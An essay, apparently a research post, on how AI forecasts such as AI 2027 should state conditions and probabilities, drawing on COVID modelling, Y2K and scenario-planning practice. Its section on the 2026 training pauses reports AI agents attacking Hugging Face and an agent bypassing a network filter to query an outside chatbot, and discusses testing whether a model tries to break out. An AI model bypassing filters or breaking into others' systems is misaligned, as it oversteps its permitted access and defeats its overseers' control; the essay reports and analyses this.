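If these figures applied to Britain, with a fatality rate of 0.23% and 80% of the country infected, the estimated death toll with no action would fall from 528,000 to about 121,000. If only 40% caught the virus, it would fall to about 61,000.

They don't seem to apply to Britain. British deaths passed 40,000 within months despite a lockdown, and the UK had more than 30,000 further deaths in the Omicron period alone. Deaths in those two periods already exceed 61,000, without counting the winter of 2020–21, although the comparison is complicated because people could catch COVID again by the time of Omicron. People also go on catching the virus after an epidemic starts to shrink, so the final share infected is higher than Joffe's threshold.

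Ioannidis's median also covers very different places. His corrected rates ran from zero to 1.54%, and the median was only 0.09% in locations where COVID had killed fewer people than the global average. Age accounts for much of the variation between populations. In *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023) estimated that the rate in New York City from March to May 2020 was 0.06% for people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% for those over 75. A country with many old people will have a much higher average rate than a young one, even if the virus is equally dangerous at any given age in both.

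Estimates for England show the same pattern. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the fatality rate at its peak in early 2021 at 0.04% for people aged 25 to 44 and 0.71% for those aged 55 to 64. By February 2023, the rate among people aged 75 and over had fallen by about 96%. Today's rate is therefore the wrong number for judging the warnings of March 2020. For the period before vaccines, *Unexposed populations and potential COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths in European countries* gives a rate close to 1% for at least part of Europe. Report 9's fatality assumption has held up fairly well.

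Its assumption about behaviour has not held up. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* describes people changing their behaviour on an unprecedented scale as cases rose, and notes that earlier epidemic models had rarely allowed for this. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends modellers against Vikram Patel, a Harvard professor who blamed their projections of "mountains of dead bodies" for causing panic. It argues that good models stated their assumptions and that the huge totals were for a world without interventions. But it grants that modellers could be asked to say outright that this worst case will never occur in practice.

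Subtracting the actual death toll from 510,000 therefore overstates how many lives the British government saved. Report 9 lacked the second baseline needed to divide the credit between the government and the public.

Comparisons between countries help only a little. By July 2020, Sweden, which had no lockdown, had about an eighth of the deaths that a model much like Imperial's had projected, which suggests that voluntary caution and milder rules can prevent many deaths. Drosten's comparison of Germany with New York and Spain suggests that acting early matters too. But people did not carry on as normal throughout the epidemic in any of these countries, so the comparisons don't directly test Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths.

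This evidence supports a weaker version of the prevention defence than the one people usually make. COVID would have killed far more people in Britain if everybody had ignored it, but that was never likely, so the full half-million deaths were probably never coming.

### The Year 2000 bug

Experts warned that computers might fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about why.

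Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, illustrates the fault by calculating the age of a person born in 1950. In 1999, a computer could subtract 50 from 99 and get 49. A year later, the same program would subtract 50 from 00 and get –50. Programmers had shortened years to two digits in the 1960s because memory was expensive, and the practice then became part of official standards. A program given a nonsensical date might carry on, fill a database with errors or stop working, and it was next to impossible to know in advance which would happen.

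The historian Loeb believes the danger was real and that people dealt with it in time. He calls the Y2K bug "a challenge that was successfully met", echoing the hope President Clinton expressed in a July 1998 speech.

The Y2K case does very well on the first three tests. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years in 1971, and in 1979 he warned that programs might fail in 2000. The remedy was to find and correct the faulty dates, which governments and companies did on a large scale in the late 1990s. The bug had an exact date, unlike an epidemic, so it is clear that they acted in time.

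Y2K sceptics compare countries that made extensive repairs with those that did little. If a few places had done nothing and suffered disasters, we could estimate what the repairs achieved elsewhere. If nobody had a disaster, much of the money may have been wasted. Sceptics often cite Italy and South Korea, which did comparatively little and avoided catastrophe. Defenders can answer that those countries may have relied less on old software, or may have used programs that foreign suppliers had already repaired, since a supplier's repair protects even customers who spent nothing. But this answer is weak because it would also explain away any country that had safely ignored the problem.

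A single machine allows a better comparison. An engineer can take a copy of an unrepaired program, set its clock to 1 January 2000 and see whether it fails, but an epidemiologist can't run a test like that on a country. If a program failed the test and its owner then repaired it, that is good evidence that the repair prevented a fault.

It is much weaker evidence of a prevented catastrophe. Clinton said that the bug might cause only "a rash of annoyances", though it could also affect electric power. To judge whether faulty programs would have caused a national emergency, one has to know how many would have failed together, which ones mattered and how quickly people could have worked around them. Tests of individual machines don't show this. So Loeb is right that the problem was real, and the sceptics may still be right that the response cost more than necessary. People who argue about whether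 Y2K was "overblown" often mean different things by the word.

### AI 2027 and the training pauses of 2026

So far, the defence that a predicted disaster was prevented has hardly applied to AI 2027. Kokotajlo attributed the delay to slower progress than in the story, not to anyone acting on the scenario. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, so people may be tempted to say that AI 2027 would have come true if the companies hadn't slowed down.

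OpenAI discovered in July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause, made in response, in reinforcement learning intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.) It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on 31 August, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

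OpenAI announced a broader stop in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI planned to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

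None of this can explain why events fell behind the scenario in 2025 or why Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI. He had acknowledged the lag by November 2025 and moved his median by early 2026, months before the first of these pauses.

They could still affect the dates that AI 2027 gives for 2027 and later, so the other tests apply to those dates. AI 2027 did name a slowdown beforehand, since one of its two endings begins with a vote to slow down after the AI misbehaves. The real companies also stopped work after their systems misbehaved, which counts in the scenario's favour. But the vote comes late in 2027, after most of the scenario's dated milestones, so that ending can't excuse a missed milestone that was due before the vote.

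The August pause also looks too small to matter much. If a company stops everything for two weeks, its later milestones move back by two weeks, even if each AI system helps to build the next, because the process resumes where it left off. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, so the delay was probably shorter, unless the pause led to something larger, such as a new law or a design change. The September pause covered much more and had no fixed end, so it could matter more.

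Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI still has the model. AI 2027's main milestones concern what the leading company has built for its own use, so a shelved release is weak evidence that those milestones have moved.

To show that the pauses changed the course of events, one would want to compare OpenAI's training schedule from before July 2026 with what it actually did. It would also help to know whether the company left its computers idle or used them for other work, and whether the postponed runs made up the lost time. If OpenAI's next models arrive on the original schedule, the pauses made little difference to their timing. Companies that kept training could serve as an imperfect comparison, since Anthropic paused some of its own work and other companies may have become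 more careful after reading about OpenAI's troubles.

So far, most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons to appear cautious. Records checked by an outside evaluator would be much more convincing.

A claim that the pauses prevented harm, and not just delay, would need a different kind of evidence. The company could run the unmodified model in a sealed copy of its environment and see whether it tries to break out again. This would be the closest equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to test for Y2K failures. If the unmodified model tries to break out and the repaired version doesn't, the company has good evidence that it prevented another such incident. Like a failed date test in 1999, this would not show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

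AI 2027 would also need evidence that its warning contributed to the pauses. The companies had a more immediate reason to pause, since their own agents had broken into other people's systems. Internal messages or testimony could show that executives had the scenario in mind when they decided to pause.

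## How should an AI scenario state its conditions?

A forecast of when AI will automate coding may miss its date if AI companies pause their training. Whether the miss counts against the forecaster depends on whether the forecast was conditional on no pause. Epidemic modellers face the same problem whenever a government changes its rules. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has brought modelling teams together since December 2020, deals with it by writing down the main assumptions before anyone runs a model.

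The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub compares several possible situations without trying to predict which of them will happen. It does this because officials have to plan months ahead, but forecasting a new disease more than three or four weeks ahead is hard even with the best models, since policy, behaviour and chance keep changing its course.

### Two factors, four scenarios

In most rounds, the organisers pick two factors and give each a high and a low value, which makes four scenarios. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) sorts the factors from the first 17 rounds into decisions, which somebody at least partly controls, and uncertainties, which no decision-maker controls. Eight rounds crossed two uncertainties, such as how severe Omicron was and how well it evaded immunity. Six crossed a decision with an uncertainty, and three contained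 only decisions.

The same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. A health agency decides how to run a vaccination campaign, but a hospital manager has no control over it. A factor's classification can also change over time. Runge and colleagues classed vaccination and distancing as decisions in early 2021 and as uncertainties by May, when the agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public chose. A slowdown in AI is likewise a decision for a president and an uncertainty for a university planning its courses, so an author needs to know which reader the scenario is for.

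Runge and colleagues think decision-makers learn most from scenarios that test each option under different assumptions about an uncertainty, because these show whether the better option depends on which assumption is true. In the hub's six rounds of this kind, the better option never did. They write that this was a relief for officials, but that it may also mean the modellers had picked uncertainties with little bearing on the decision.

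The hub's seventh round shows how many conditions a scenario may need to state. In late June 2021, American vaccination was slowing and the Delta variant was spreading. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes how nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the country and for every state up to 1 January 2022. In the scenarios, vaccination would level off at either 80% or 70% of people aged 12 and over by the end of December, and Delta would be either 40% or 60% more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant. The organisers took both vaccination levels from surveys of how many people were willing to be vaccinated. They also specified how well each vaccine worked after each dose, and told the teams to assume that nobody would receive the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after 4 July.

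Even this careful design has a flaw. The paper's text describes vaccine efficacy as the same throughout, but its table of scenarios lists two doses of the main vaccines as 90% effective when Delta spreads less easily and 85% effective when it spreads more easily. If the table is right, anyone who compares the two levels of transmissibility is also comparing two levels of vaccine protection.

With low vaccination and high transmissibility, the teams' combined median was 96,000 deaths over the six months (95% range: 27,000 to 476,000). Raising vaccination to 80% reduced the median by 21,000 deaths. A health official could use that difference to decide how hard to push for vaccination, without knowing which scenario was more likely.

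At least some of the press coverage also kept the conditions. 3 News Now's *Johns Hopkins researchers release fall COVID-19 projections* gave the best case as 3 million more cases, and explained in the same sentence that this assumed a high vaccination rate and a variant with low transmission. A reporter can do that easily when the conditions are short and come with the number. In a later summary, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began a finding about vaccine recommendations with "Assuming high immune escape", so anyone who quotes the whole sentence includes the condition. The Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) warned that the new variant in its scenarios was "purely hypothetical".

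The real Delta wave was much larger than the teams had projected. For the first nine weeks, reported cases were above the 95% range of all four scenarios. Truelove and colleagues say that these were conditional projections and not forecasts, but they also say that the real variant closely resembled the one in the two high-transmissibility scenarios, so the distinction doesn't excuse the miss. A likely cause is an assumption that nobody had written into the scenarios. Eight of the nine teams had left out waning immunity, the gradual loss of protection after infection or vaccination, so their models had too few people left to infect.

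In a preprint of the same title that September, Truelove, Smith and colleagues (2021) had already listed waning immunity among the things the scenarios did not specify. The hub made waning immunity the subject of its next round. Written conditions made this kind of correction easier because everyone could see that Delta had behaved roughly as assumed, so the modellers had to look for the fault in their models.

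### What was the AI Futures Project forecasting?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were forecasts of when AI milestones would actually arrive, or of when they would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. But the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly left them out. The project decided that from then on its forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible".

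This has several advantages. Everyone on the team answers the same question, and it is about technology, which they have studied, rather than what Congress or the Chinese government will do. The forecast no longer depends on how people respond to it. It is also useful to a politician considering a slowdown who, like the governor in Schroeder's example, needs to know what would happen without one.

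But most readers want to know when AI will actually automate their work, and they can't learn that from the new forecasts without estimating the chance and length of a slowdown themselves. The forecasters found that part too uncertain to be informative.

The new condition also makes it harder to show that the forecasts are wrong. If AI automates coding well before the forecast date even though companies have paused, that is evidence that the forecast was too late, because without the pauses the milestone would presumably have come at least as early. But if AI automates coding well after the date, the forecasters can always blame the pauses. Critics of AI 2027 complained that its dates were too early, which is the error that the new condition makes difficult to establish.

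The condition's vague wording makes this worse. The project gives the absence of government intervention as an example of what it means, but doesn't say whether a slowdown includes a company's own safety pause, a court case, or a town's refusal to permit a data centre. Read literally, the condition probably never holds, since no company works as fast as technology alone would allow. Even read loosely, it may not have held in the month the project adopted it, because OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks.

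It would be wrong to go back and read the earlier forecasts as conditional too. Some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown and others may have allowed for one, so no single reading fits them all. Nobody recorded how much any of them had added for delay, so it can't be subtracted now. The published materials also suggested that the forecasts were unconditional, and readers were entitled to rely on them. Letting authors choose a forecast's meaning after seeing events would let them pick whichever meaning made them right.

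An interview recorded in late July, weeks before the clarification, shows how much the missing condition can matter. The summary of 80,000 Hours' podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, but doesn't specify whether that date allows for a slowdown. If it does, he thought there was a 50% chance of full automation by then. If it doesn't, and we assume a hypothetical 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule out full automation by then, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

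The change also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. The project reported in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter. If a forecaster used to allow for deliberate delay, removing that allowance would make their dates earlier even if nothing had happened in AI. In January 2026, reporters made a similar mistake when they compared a modal year with a median. Now even comparing two medians could mislead them.

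### Two endings, a recommendation and a set of futures

AI 2027 shows that events might go differently by giving two endings, divided by a vote. The vote is a good condition in that it is easy to observe and is a decision real people could face. But in the slowdown ending the company's safer design also works, so a reader can't tell how much of the happier outcome comes from slowing down and how much from the safety problem turning out to be solvable.

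The hub's method would give four endings, one for each combination of how the vote goes and whether the safety problem is easy or hard. In the two missing endings, the world either races and still keeps control of AI, or slows down and loses control anyway. Kokotajlo's team would take the second of these seriously, since he told 80,000 Hours in the July interview that there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed the team's plan for slowing down.

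That plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, which is accurate for its central event, a deal between the United States and China to hold back superintelligence. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Combined with Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under such a plan, that gives only about a 4–17% chance that the world follows one and also avoids catastrophe.

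The recommendation label is less accurate for the rest of the story. According to Astral Codex Ten, the story's rule is that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart it when that is in their interest. The good choices are a condition, and much of what follows is a projection of what would happen if America made them. In the plan, China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie, and inspectors find 98.5% of existing AI chips. If a critic argues that China would refuse, or that inspectors would miss far more chips, the authors can't reply that they were only making a recommendation, because the recommendation depends on both projections.

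Plan A also says that in its story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't made the deal. This may be the easiest part of the plan to test, because 2030 is close and governments may well not act. Plan A should say whether 2030 is a median estimate, a modal year or just a convenient date for the plot, since leaving that unclear caused so much trouble with AI 2027.

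Early readers mostly understood that Plan A was labelled a proposal. 80,000 Hours told its audience that it was not a prediction, though a segment of the interview covered which parts were recommendations and which were predictions. One commenter under the project's announcement praised the detail, then listed political assumptions that the plan had left unstated. The commenter wrote that the plan takes for granted that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. The commenter asked for more attention to politics, even if only a list of the assumptions. A hostile headline writer may pay more attention to the year in the title than these readers did. They were interested and mostly friendly, and one of the plan's explainers, Scott Alexander, had helped to write it.

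*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each rather than a single story. The scenarios are arranged by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control it. The report states each scenario's baseline assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, AI companies run out of good data, agents remain unreliable at long tasks and investors lose interest. The two endings depend on an uncertainty rather than a decision, namely whether one enormous training run in 2027 produces a much better system.

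CFG explains that it began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. Its researchers reduced these to about ten by discarding those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouping the rest. Several of the questions have clear thresholds. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster, and a safety treaty counts if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

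Other definitions are weaker. CFG first defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year and later as at least one year. It discards the combination of a narrow lead and a clear front-runner unless there is a treaty. That makes sense under the first definition, since a clear front-runner must be at least a year ahead. Under the second, the two conditions are compatible and CFG had no reason to discard them.

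CFG also chose not to say how likely its scenarios are, and counting endings is a poor way to estimate this. The set omits futures in which powerful open models are available to everyone without large-scale misuse. CFG says it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they are unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it makes the set a poor guide to how worried to be about open models.

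### What makes a condition usable?

A condition is usable if two people who disagree about AI could check it and get the same answer. They need to be able to observe it, so Runge and colleagues advise modellers to choose factors that somebody can eventually measure. Anyone can look up how many people received a vaccine, but how far a new variant escaped immunity may remain unknown even after the wave is over. CFG's question of whether any method "robustly ensures" that very advanced AI shares its developer's goals is also hard to check, because developers might believe they have such a method and be wrong.

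The condition also needs dates. Without them, an author can keep waiting for it to hold, or use a brief lapse to cancel a projection that had years to run. Most of CFG's nine questions have no deadline, though the stories built on them specify years. The hub's vaccination levels applied to 31 December 2021, so everybody knew when to check them.

Authors have to set the condition before they know the outcome, and keep a dated copy. The AI Futures Project edited its supplementary materials when it changed the meaning of its forecasts. Such an edit helps new readers, but anyone judging an older forecast needs the text from when the forecast came out.

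Finally, the condition has to be narrow. "No government intervention" could fail because of a law that only requires companies to file a form. A better condition names the kind of action, how large it must be and who decides whether it has happened. It also helps to state how surprises outside the condition will be treated. The fairest rule is to count them against the author, as waning immunity counted against the hub's models. Otherwise the author can treat any unexpected event as a condition after the fact.

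### What if the condition never holds?

A sceptic may reply that stating conditions this carefully only makes it easier for authors to excuse failed forecasts. If a projection assumes that nobody slows AI down, and somebody always does, the author can never be proved wrong. This is especially awkward for the AI Futures Project because it recommends a slowdown. If it persuades governments, its own forecasts will be impossible to check.

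The objection is right about any single projection whose condition fails, and the projection's author deserves neither blame nor credit for the outcome. But such a projection can still be useful. The hub's first round included a scenario with no vaccination, although the United States had already approved a vaccine, because officials wanted to see what vaccination would achieve. *EpiNarrate* (2026) reports that the hub did the same for the 2025–26 season.

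Authors can make it much harder to blame a failed forecast on an unmet condition by also projecting what happens if the condition fails. An author who gives a date for automated coding without a slowdown could add a date for a one-year slowdown, so that at least one of the two could be tested. Authors can also predict things that should happen before anyone has had time to intervene. For instance, CFG's "Plateau" has AI progress levelling off further by late 2026. Kokotajlo thinks instead that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing at an accelerating rate, though he concedes that METR's tests have become too easy to show this clearly. Finally, authors can say in advance how much a small breach of the condition matters, for example by moving the deadline back by the length of any short pause.

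Suppose an author has written, "AI could soon replace most programmers unless governments step in." Nearly every word of this allows an escape. A version with proper conditions would be longer and duller:

> Suppose that from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 neither the United States nor China has a law, order or treaty in force that caps the computing power a company may use to train an AI model. Suppose also that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announces pauses totaling more than 60 days in training its most capable models. Then, by 31 December 2028, AI systems in at least one of these companies will have written and approved 95% of its new code for three months in a row, with no person editing or reviewing it, according to an outside auditor.

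The new sentence settles in advance several arguments people would otherwise have in 2029. American limits on selling chips to China don't void it, because they restrict sales, not training. A two-week pause doesn't void it either. If no auditor has checked by the deadline, the author should agree to count the milestone as missed.

It is also a much smaller claim than the original, since it concerns code at three companies rather than most programmers' jobs. An author who finds it disappointing may not have had good grounds for the larger claim. The author still needs to attach a probability to "will" and add a sentence for the other case, such as "If a cap takes effect before any of these companies reaches the milestone, none will reach it before 2031." Then if Congress passes a cap in March 2028, the second projection replaces the first.

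## How should an AI scenario state its probabilities?

Suppose a forecaster has settled exactly what she means by "AI automates coding" and on what conditions her forecast depends. At the start of 2026 she writes down these chances, which are invented:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
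| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

Her modal year is 2027, and her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. If she puts 2027 in a scenario's title, she has named the most likely year but still has an 82% chance of being wrong. Of those 82 percentage points, 74 belong to later years or to never, so if she is wrong, there is about a 90% chance that the scenario will look like a false alarm.

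Real forecasts have a similar shape. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out a 10% chance at each end, runs from 2027 to after 2050.

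A commenter under Ord's essay explained why the peak comes before the median with the example of a job that takes four months when you list the steps and six when you allow for delays. A scenario is much like the list of steps. The list is easier for a colleague to check, but the six-month estimate should go in the calendar.

### How detail lowers the odds

A scenario also describes how events unfold. Suppose the forecaster's story has five more steps after AI automates coding, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened:

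0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Once AI automates coding, the rest of the story has only a one in three chance of happening. If that chance doesn't depend on the year, she has a 6% chance (0.18 × 0.33) of being right about both the year and the five steps.

But the 33% covers only one route to the ending. If there is a 30% chance of reaching the same ending after that route fails, the ending's total chance is 0.33 + (0.67 × 0.3), or 53%. The forecaster can consistently think that her story is improbable and that its ending is more likely than not. She needs to publish both numbers, because readers who see only one will probably apply it to the other.

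Leaving surprises out of a story doesn't make it probable either. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, as in Eli Lifland's example, 32 months pass without one only about 38% of the time. There is a 37% chance of exactly one upheaval and a 25% chance of two or more. But a story with its only upheaval in one particular month has about a 1% chance, so adding a war in March makes the plot more typical and far less likely to come true. Lifland told AXRP that adding such events would also have given critics more to criticize, because each exact event would probably never happen. An author can avoid this dilemma by leaving upheavals out of the plot and stating their probability at the front.

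### What happens to a single year

Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "four years", nearly everyone would take him to mean between three and five. Most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will read it as a median. Ord expects some of these complaints when 2027 comes, and worries that people will dismiss a whole community along with the date. He blames media outlets for reporting AI 2027 as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. The media are not solely to blame, however, because AI 2027 gave "predictive accuracy" as its goal on its front page.

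Ord's forecast shows how easily a summary can drop a range. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. The summary of his August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "consuming point estimates and discarding the error bars" among the common mistakes. A few lines later, it gives Ord's view as "Transformative AI is likely a decade away", without the interval.

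One of AI 2027's authors, answering a critic under *Broad Timelines*, said that setting a story in the modal year seemed fine if the year lay roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were transparent about it. In the invented forecast, the end of 2027 is the 26th percentile, so the title with an 82% chance of being wrong meets the first condition. Whether the title is acceptable then depends almost entirely on how transparent the authors are.

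An author can still have good reasons to write about an early year. Another commenter pointed out that it may be prudent to warn people of a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. A third gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, partly because work aimed at them has more effect. An author who chooses an early year for its importance rather than its probability should tell readers so, or they will take the date for a median.

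### Four ways to report a forecast

The most complete way to state probabilities is to publish the whole distribution, as in the table above, because readers have different deadlines. Ord uses his whole distribution, not just its median of 2038, to decide whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

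Many people can't read a distribution, though. A commenter said that explaining one to most friends would take an hour. Ord's simpler version, which divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, is worth copying. It gives a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Readers have only four numbers to take in, which add up to 100% and make it harder to act as if the most likely term were certain.

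A median with a range takes less space, and the experiments on official statistics suggest that adding the range reduces trust only slightly. Another commenter under *Broad Timelines* proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as Americans do when reporting the test scores of students admitted to a university. The commenter with the napkin thought over 90% of people would find three numbers more confusing than two.

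Ranges also have a technical problem when used for AI. In the invented forecast, the 75th percentile falls in "later or never", so it has no date. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195. A range like that shows how unsure he is but gives a planner little to use. It is usually better to state the chance of the event by each of two or three dates, such as 26% by the end of 2027 and 51% by the end of 2029.

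For conversation, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to remember, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. "About one in four by the end of 2027" is just as short and much clearer.

A scenario with forks can give a probability at each one, so that readers who disagree about a single step can replace its number and keep the rest. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the whole sequence has a 33% chance, and a sceptic who gives one step 40% instead gets 16%. AI 2027 has one main fork, the vote on whether to slow down, and its authors said that the ending in which the company races on was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had different probabilities for the slowdown ending. AI 2027 could have printed each author's number beside the vote.

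Branch probabilities go wrong when authors judge each step on its own. Suppose five steps each look 80% likely in isolation but tend to occur together, so that once the first has happened, each of the others is 95% likely. The whole sequence then has a 65% chance of happening, about twice the 33% that comes from multiplying the separate estimates.

The remaining way is to write several scenarios that span the range. For the invented forecast, there could be one story for arrival by the end of 2027 (26%), one for 2028 to 2030 (34%) and one for later or never (40%). The late story must change more than the dates, because Ord points out that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a strong Chinese chip industry, a war over Taiwan or double-digit unemployment. Writing three plausible worlds takes far more work than writing one. Readers may also assume that the three stories are equally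 likely, or share only the most frightening one, so each needs its percentage on its first page.

A group of authors also has to say whose probabilities it is publishing. According to the co-author who commented on *Broad Timelines*, AI 2027 was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view. The co-author preferred giving one person the final say to designing by committee. That is a sensible way to write a coherent story, but readers have to know about it. For forecasts, Ord suggests averaging several experts' distributions instead. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had very different medians for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a great deal.

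In all four formats, the event needs a clear definition. A commenter complained that people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity". Ord replied that precise definitions can also distort a forecast. If the milestone is replacing 99% of remote jobs, the forecast may depend on the last few jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, and those jobs matter little for his purpose. He has a point about private planning, where a vague threshold may be the one that matters. For a published forecast that strangers will check, the commenter's worry seems more important.

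### What did Anthropic predict?

When Anthropic published its recommendations for American AI policy in March 2025, it wrote on its website, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks. It gave dates and a fairly detailed definition, but no probability.

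That autumn, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tried to establish what would show the prediction to be wrong. Redwood had to supply much of the answer itself. It set the deadline at the start of July 2027 and took the prediction to include AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, which staff at AI companies should be able to recognise. It also had to guess the probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" sounded like more than 50%, while words such as "could" in other statements sounded more like 25% or above. Redwood settled on about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%.

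The guess makes a large difference to what a miss would mean. Suppose July 2027 comes without powerful AI, an outcome Redwood gave a 94% chance. If Anthropic meant a 25% chance of powerful AI by then, it gave that outcome a 75% chance, and the miss favours Redwood by only 94 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. If Anthropic meant 75%, the miss favours Redwood by 94 to 25, or nearly 4 to 1. The first ratio is very weak evidence against Anthropic's dates, while the second is a good reason to trust them less. Only Anthropic can say which number it meant, and after a miss it would have a motive to choose the lower one.

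Redwood also wanted predictions it could check sooner, but it found none for early 2026 that would test Anthropic's view, apart from remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how much code AI would write. So it built a timeline on Anthropic's behalf, mainly by compressing the rest of AI 2027's timeline into about 60% of the time. In this version, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026, and powerful AI exists in March 2027. Because Redwood wrote the timeline, Anthropic can disown any part of it. Redwood was more open about its own view, writing that if June 2026 matched this timeline, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%.

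Anthropic's documents make the claim with different degrees of confidence. The sentence on the website cites Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Redwood Research points out that he wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In the submission that the web page summarises, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker than the website's "we expect" and covers all of 2027. But Anthropic also wrote in the submission's introduction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80% by then.

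Amodei's other statements from early 2025, which Ord quotes, don't settle the matter. In January he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". That could mean a chance above 50%, or only that no other two consecutive years were likelier. In the invented forecast, 2026 and 2027 have a combined chance of just 26%, even though they are likelier than any other two consecutive years listed except 2027 and 2028. A month later he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

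Amodei's wording in January 2026 is no more precise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off, and that there was "a strong chance it could be very soon". He also wrote that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but "a strong chance" is a statement of likelihood. The disclaimer mostly concerns the dangers he describes later, though he gives slower AI progress as the most obvious way he could be wrong.

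In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the predictable improvement of AI with more computing power) continued "for only a year or two longer". He gave no probability that they would continue and no number for "likely". A year or two from June 2026 means mid-2027 to mid-2028, somewhat later than the dates on the website. But outsiders can't tell whether he has changed his mind, because they don't know what probability he originally gave to early 2027. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. If that happens, people will also have to argue about whether the original prediction allowed for a slowdown.

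On 28 November 2026, with barely a month of "late 2026" left, Anthropic's web page still had the sentence from March 2025. It would have been wrong to rewrite an old announcement quietly, but Anthropic could have added a dated note with its current probability to tell readers whether it still meant the sentence.

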